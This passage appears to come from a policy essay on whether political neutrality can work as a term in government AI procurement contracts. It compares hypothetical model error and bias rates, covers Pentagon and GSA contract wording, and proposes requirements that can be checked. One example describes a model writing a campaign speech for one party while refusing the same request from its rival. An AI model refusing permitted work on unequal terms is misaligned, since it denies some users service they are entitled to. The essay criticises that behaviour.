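The ideal of neutrality sometimes settles which of two models is better. Suppose model A gets 4 per cent of political facts wrong and treats one side worse in 20 out of 100 paired requests, while model B gets 3 per cent wrong and treats one side worse in 10. Anyone who cares about accuracy and equal treatment should prefer B, whatever weight they give to each. But if model C gets only 2 per cent wrong and treats one side worse in 25 pairs, nobody can rank B and C without deciding how much each fault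 matters. Neutrality can therefore rule out some models and leave a choice among the rest. It also rules out some behaviour by almost any reasonable standard, such as writing a campaign speech for one mainstream party and refusing the same request from its rival.

Even if neutrality works as an aim, it may make a poor contract term. If nobody can fully comply, an official can find a violation in any model, and may look harder at companies the government dislikes. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the Pentagon's broad wording unevenly and that the wording could deter smaller contractors. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the GSA's retreat reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

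"Reasonable efforts" suits an unattainable ideal better than "ensure" does, because a company can show what it tried. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another campaign group, thinks an administration with a political agenda could still interpret the new wording broadly, though he sees less opportunity for abuse than before. Agencies could reduce that opportunity by setting requirements they can check. For example, a contract might require a model to state well-supported facts regardless of which party they embarrass, and to accept or refuse matching requests from both parties on the same terms. The contract would also have to name the topics the second rule covers, so people could challenge the buyer's value judgements before anyone trained or tested the model.
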